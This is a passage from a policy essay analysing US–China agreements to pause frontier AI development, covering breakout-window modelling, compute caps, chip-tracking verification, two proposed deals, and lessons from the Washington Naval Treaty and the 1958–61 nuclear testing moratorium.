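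Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring, so these dates are not forecasts. He also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in his scenario a leader overtaken during the pause restarts and still finishes first. When he replaces the example's risks with the much higher ones from his model of AI development, the agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it.

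### What a cap on construction would change

The window shrinks in Gan's model because compute keeps growing. He acknowledges that he takes this growth as given, and he does not analyse a cap on new data centres. Extending his equations gives a rough idea of what a cap in both countries would do. The first row below is his result, and the other two are inferences that go beyond the paper.

| Compute in both countries | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
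|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every six months | 12 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Sites under construction open in the first year, then growth stops | 12 months | About 10 months | About 10 months |
| Growth stops at once | About 15 months | About 15 months | About 15 months |

In both capped cases the window stays above the 6.9 months the example requires, so the agreement could last the whole pause. Even a ban limited to new sites would be enough, although it would take a year to have its full effect. The cap might also make monitoring cheaper.

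A cap on computing power has to cover the trailing country, China, as well as the United States. If only the United States paused, Chinese computing power would keep growing, and the United States would have less and less time to respond to a Chinese breakout. It would also restart with fewer chips than if it had never paused.

Both governments would have to judge whether the extra time was worth the lost computing power. In the example with a 12-month window, the agreement would fail from the start if a cap took away more than about 16% of what each country gains by cooperating. A cap would also preserve the American lead in hardware, which China would probably regard as the main defect of the deal. Negotiators could let China build up to an agreed level, but a follower with more compute catches up faster. A cap also would not stop researchers from secretly finding more efficient algorithms,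 which would shorten the window even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

### Two proposed agreements

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They first halt new training runs, then let their companies resume at a pace that both governments control. From 2035 to 2040 they pause again, holding AI models at the level of top human experts, and use those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

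Scher and colleagues want a longer and stricter halt. Their proposed agreement would keep the training-run ceiling described earlier in place until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier progress | Resumes under a ceiling that both countries raise together, then pauses for five years | Stops until developers can proceed safely |
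| Existing chips | Nearly all move to sites that the other country can audit | Clusters above 16 H100s move to declared sites within 120 days |
| New chips | The two countries control the supply jointly, with auditors in the factories | Inspectors follow each chip from the factory, and the two countries may cap yearly output |
| New data centres | Go up in third countries, where the rival could seize them | Can open as declared, monitored sites |
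| Research | Companies must share their algorithms | Governments restrict work on stronger general models and better AI chips |

Both proposals depend on the narrow supply chain for chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, partly because many data centres don't train AI.

Scher and colleagues would let factories keep making AI chips because the chips have valuable uses, but production would stop at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. The United States and China could also limit total yearly output, so that countries could replace ageing chips and expand modestly but not stockpile enough for a quick breakout. This optional limit comes closest to the cap in the table above, but the two governments would have to agree each time they used it.

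Under the same draft, member countries could normally sell one another chips, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that chips become outdated within a few years, whereas a country that built factories and then left the agreement could produce chips for many years. They also considered having countries destroy existing chips and stop making new ones. That might make a breakout take a decade or more, but they doubted that the extra time was worth losing every service that runs on the chips.

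The AI Futures Project, by contrast, calls for building more data centres, partly to do more safety research. To make them less useful to a country that breaks the deal, China would build its new sites in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would move to seize the other's sites, and the owner would destroy its chips to prevent their capture. The group calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen thinks building more is a good idea only if fast progress has large benefits and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable.

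The third condition is the weakest. If both governments were sure that the chips would not survive a breakout, neither would gain much by using them to attempt one. But in a crisis, the owner would have to destroy some of its most valuable property, and its rival would have to send forces into a third country. Canada or Mongolia might try to prevent both. A government that hoped to end the crisis by negotiating would probably hesitate, and a country planning a breakout could count on that hesitation.

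Plan A's second pause would also be long by Gan's standard. Extending his formula for two equally advanced countries to five years leaves a response window of about two weeks at the end, if a 12-month lead is decisive. This unrealistically assumes that compute grows about a thousandfold, but much slower growth would still shorten the window. The plan therefore needs either much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example or a believable threat to the chips.

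In a reply to Mowshowitz's review, a commenter speaking for the deal's designers estimated a chance of about 50% that the deal would dissolve or degrade significantly by 2040, and a 10% chance that a secret project would match top human experts by then. The designers cite the history of nuclear arms control. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia broke down in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. Because the deal might not last, they would use the years of cooperation to make progress on safety, whereas Scher and colleagues think that stronger models are too dangerous to build for now. The two groups disagree about how long a deal can last and whether more capable models would help researchers make AI safe.

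A deal also needs a way to settle disagreements between the two countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has a lot of detail on making compute visible but no real procedures for making decisions. Scher and colleagues propose a council, including the United States and China, that would act only by consensus and let either country veto the technical staff's decisions. This would protect both countries from being outvoted, but it would also let either block a tighter rule that inspectors asked for.

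Either agreement would also have to monitor consumer hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A's designers suggest that governments redesign consumer chips or trade permits for making them if output seems likely to roughly double. Otherwise, a country might gather enough ordinary chips to train AI without attracting notice.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

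Rival powers have limited an expensive building race before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large fleets of battleships. When the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921, he offered to scrap 15 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that the United States was still building, even though it had already spent about $330 million on them. A deal would save the much larger cost of finishing the ships and matching whatever Britain and Japan built next.

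The five powers that signed the treaty in February 1922 capped the total tonnage of their capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. They also limited each ship to 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, agreed to start no new ones for ten years. The United States finished two of the 15 ships as battleships, converted two into aircraft carriers and gave up the rest.

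The countries had no inspectors, so they reported their new ships to one another and relied on naval attachés, spies and newspapers for other information. This worked fairly well for battleships because a shipyard needs years to build one and can't easily hide it. A country that discovered a violation would have had time to start building too, so cheating offered little advantage.

Competition moved to ships that the treaty restricted less. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and it set no limits on submarines. Navies began building cruisers up to the maximum size, and some Japanese and Italian ones secretly exceeded it. A conference in Geneva failed to settle the matter in 1927, and Britain, the United States and Japan did not agree on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines until 1930, eight years after the first treaty.

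AI companies could likewise shift to smaller sites, more powerful chips or better algorithms. An agreement that limits construction therefore needs to count total computing power and let its administrators revise its definitions faster than the naval powers did.

The treaty also shows what can happen when a country accepts an inferior position. Japan's navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but Japan settled for 60% after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and its obligations ended two years later. In 1937 it began building the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's weight limit. A deal that fixed China's compute at a fraction of America's could cause similar resentment, even if China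 had good reasons to sign.

In other respects, the naval comparison makes AI agreements look more promising than they are. Battleships earned nothing, so governments saved money by not building them, whereas a company that stops building data centres gives up sales. The naval powers also limited the weapon itself, while a cap on data centres would still let companies train stronger models on their existing chips. A company can reassign those chips to training in days, whereas the two American carriers took years to convert. The naval treaty held for 14 years largely because a country that broke it would have needed years to gain from doing so.

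### The nuclear testing moratorium

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a closer parallel to a pause on AI research. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. The United States and Britain completed their own tests and offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks began in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, then stopped as well. Each country timed its halt to follow a burst of testing, much as a company might propose a pause just after releasing a new model.

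The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held back from nuclear testing for almost three years without a treaty or any other agreement they could enforce. In December 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume but would give notice first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, promised not to test unless the Western powers did. The three countries continued to hold back even after France, which had joined neither the talks nor the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

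Verification was the main obstacle to a nuclear test ban treaty. Experts from both sides agreed in 1958 on a worldwide network of up to 170 monitoring posts on land. American scientists then found that underground explosions were harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. The United States wanted more inspections on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union suspected that inspectors would be spies.

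On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had evidently been preparing for some time. The United States resumed with a small underground test on 15 September but was not ready for a major atmospheric series until the following April. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He added that a free society could not keep its best scientists on standby for tests that might never take place.

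An AI company would have a similar problem with its researchers. If it kept them ready to resume work, its competitors would doubt its promise, but if it let them go, it might be slow to respond to a breakout. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in responding shortens the life of the agreement by eight months.

The nuclear testing moratorium limited testing but not production, and the American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads to more than 22,000 between 1958 and 1961. A pause on AI research that let companies keep adding chips would be similar. But more chips make AI research faster, whereas more warheads did not by themselves make the next generation of weapons easier to design. A country would therefore have more to gain by breaking such a pause than the Soviet Union had when it resumed testing in 1961.

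Violations are also harder to detect in AI. The Soviet Union could not have resumed its main programme unnoticed, because other countries could detect a large atmospheric explosion within days from its fallout and pressure waves. A frontier training run leaves no such trace, so very small nuclear tests are a closer parallel. During the moratorium, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly conducted tests that released almost no nuclear energy, which the government did not regard as violations. AI researchers could similarly learn a good deal from small experiments while their governments claimed to be honouring a pause.

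In 1963, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which each country could detect from outside. The treaty left out underground tests, which were not detectable in this way. The ban has lasted, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on to conduct most of their tests underground. An AI agreement that began with what outsiders can see, such as large new data centres, might be just as durable, but it would need inspectors at existing sites to keep research from continuing there.
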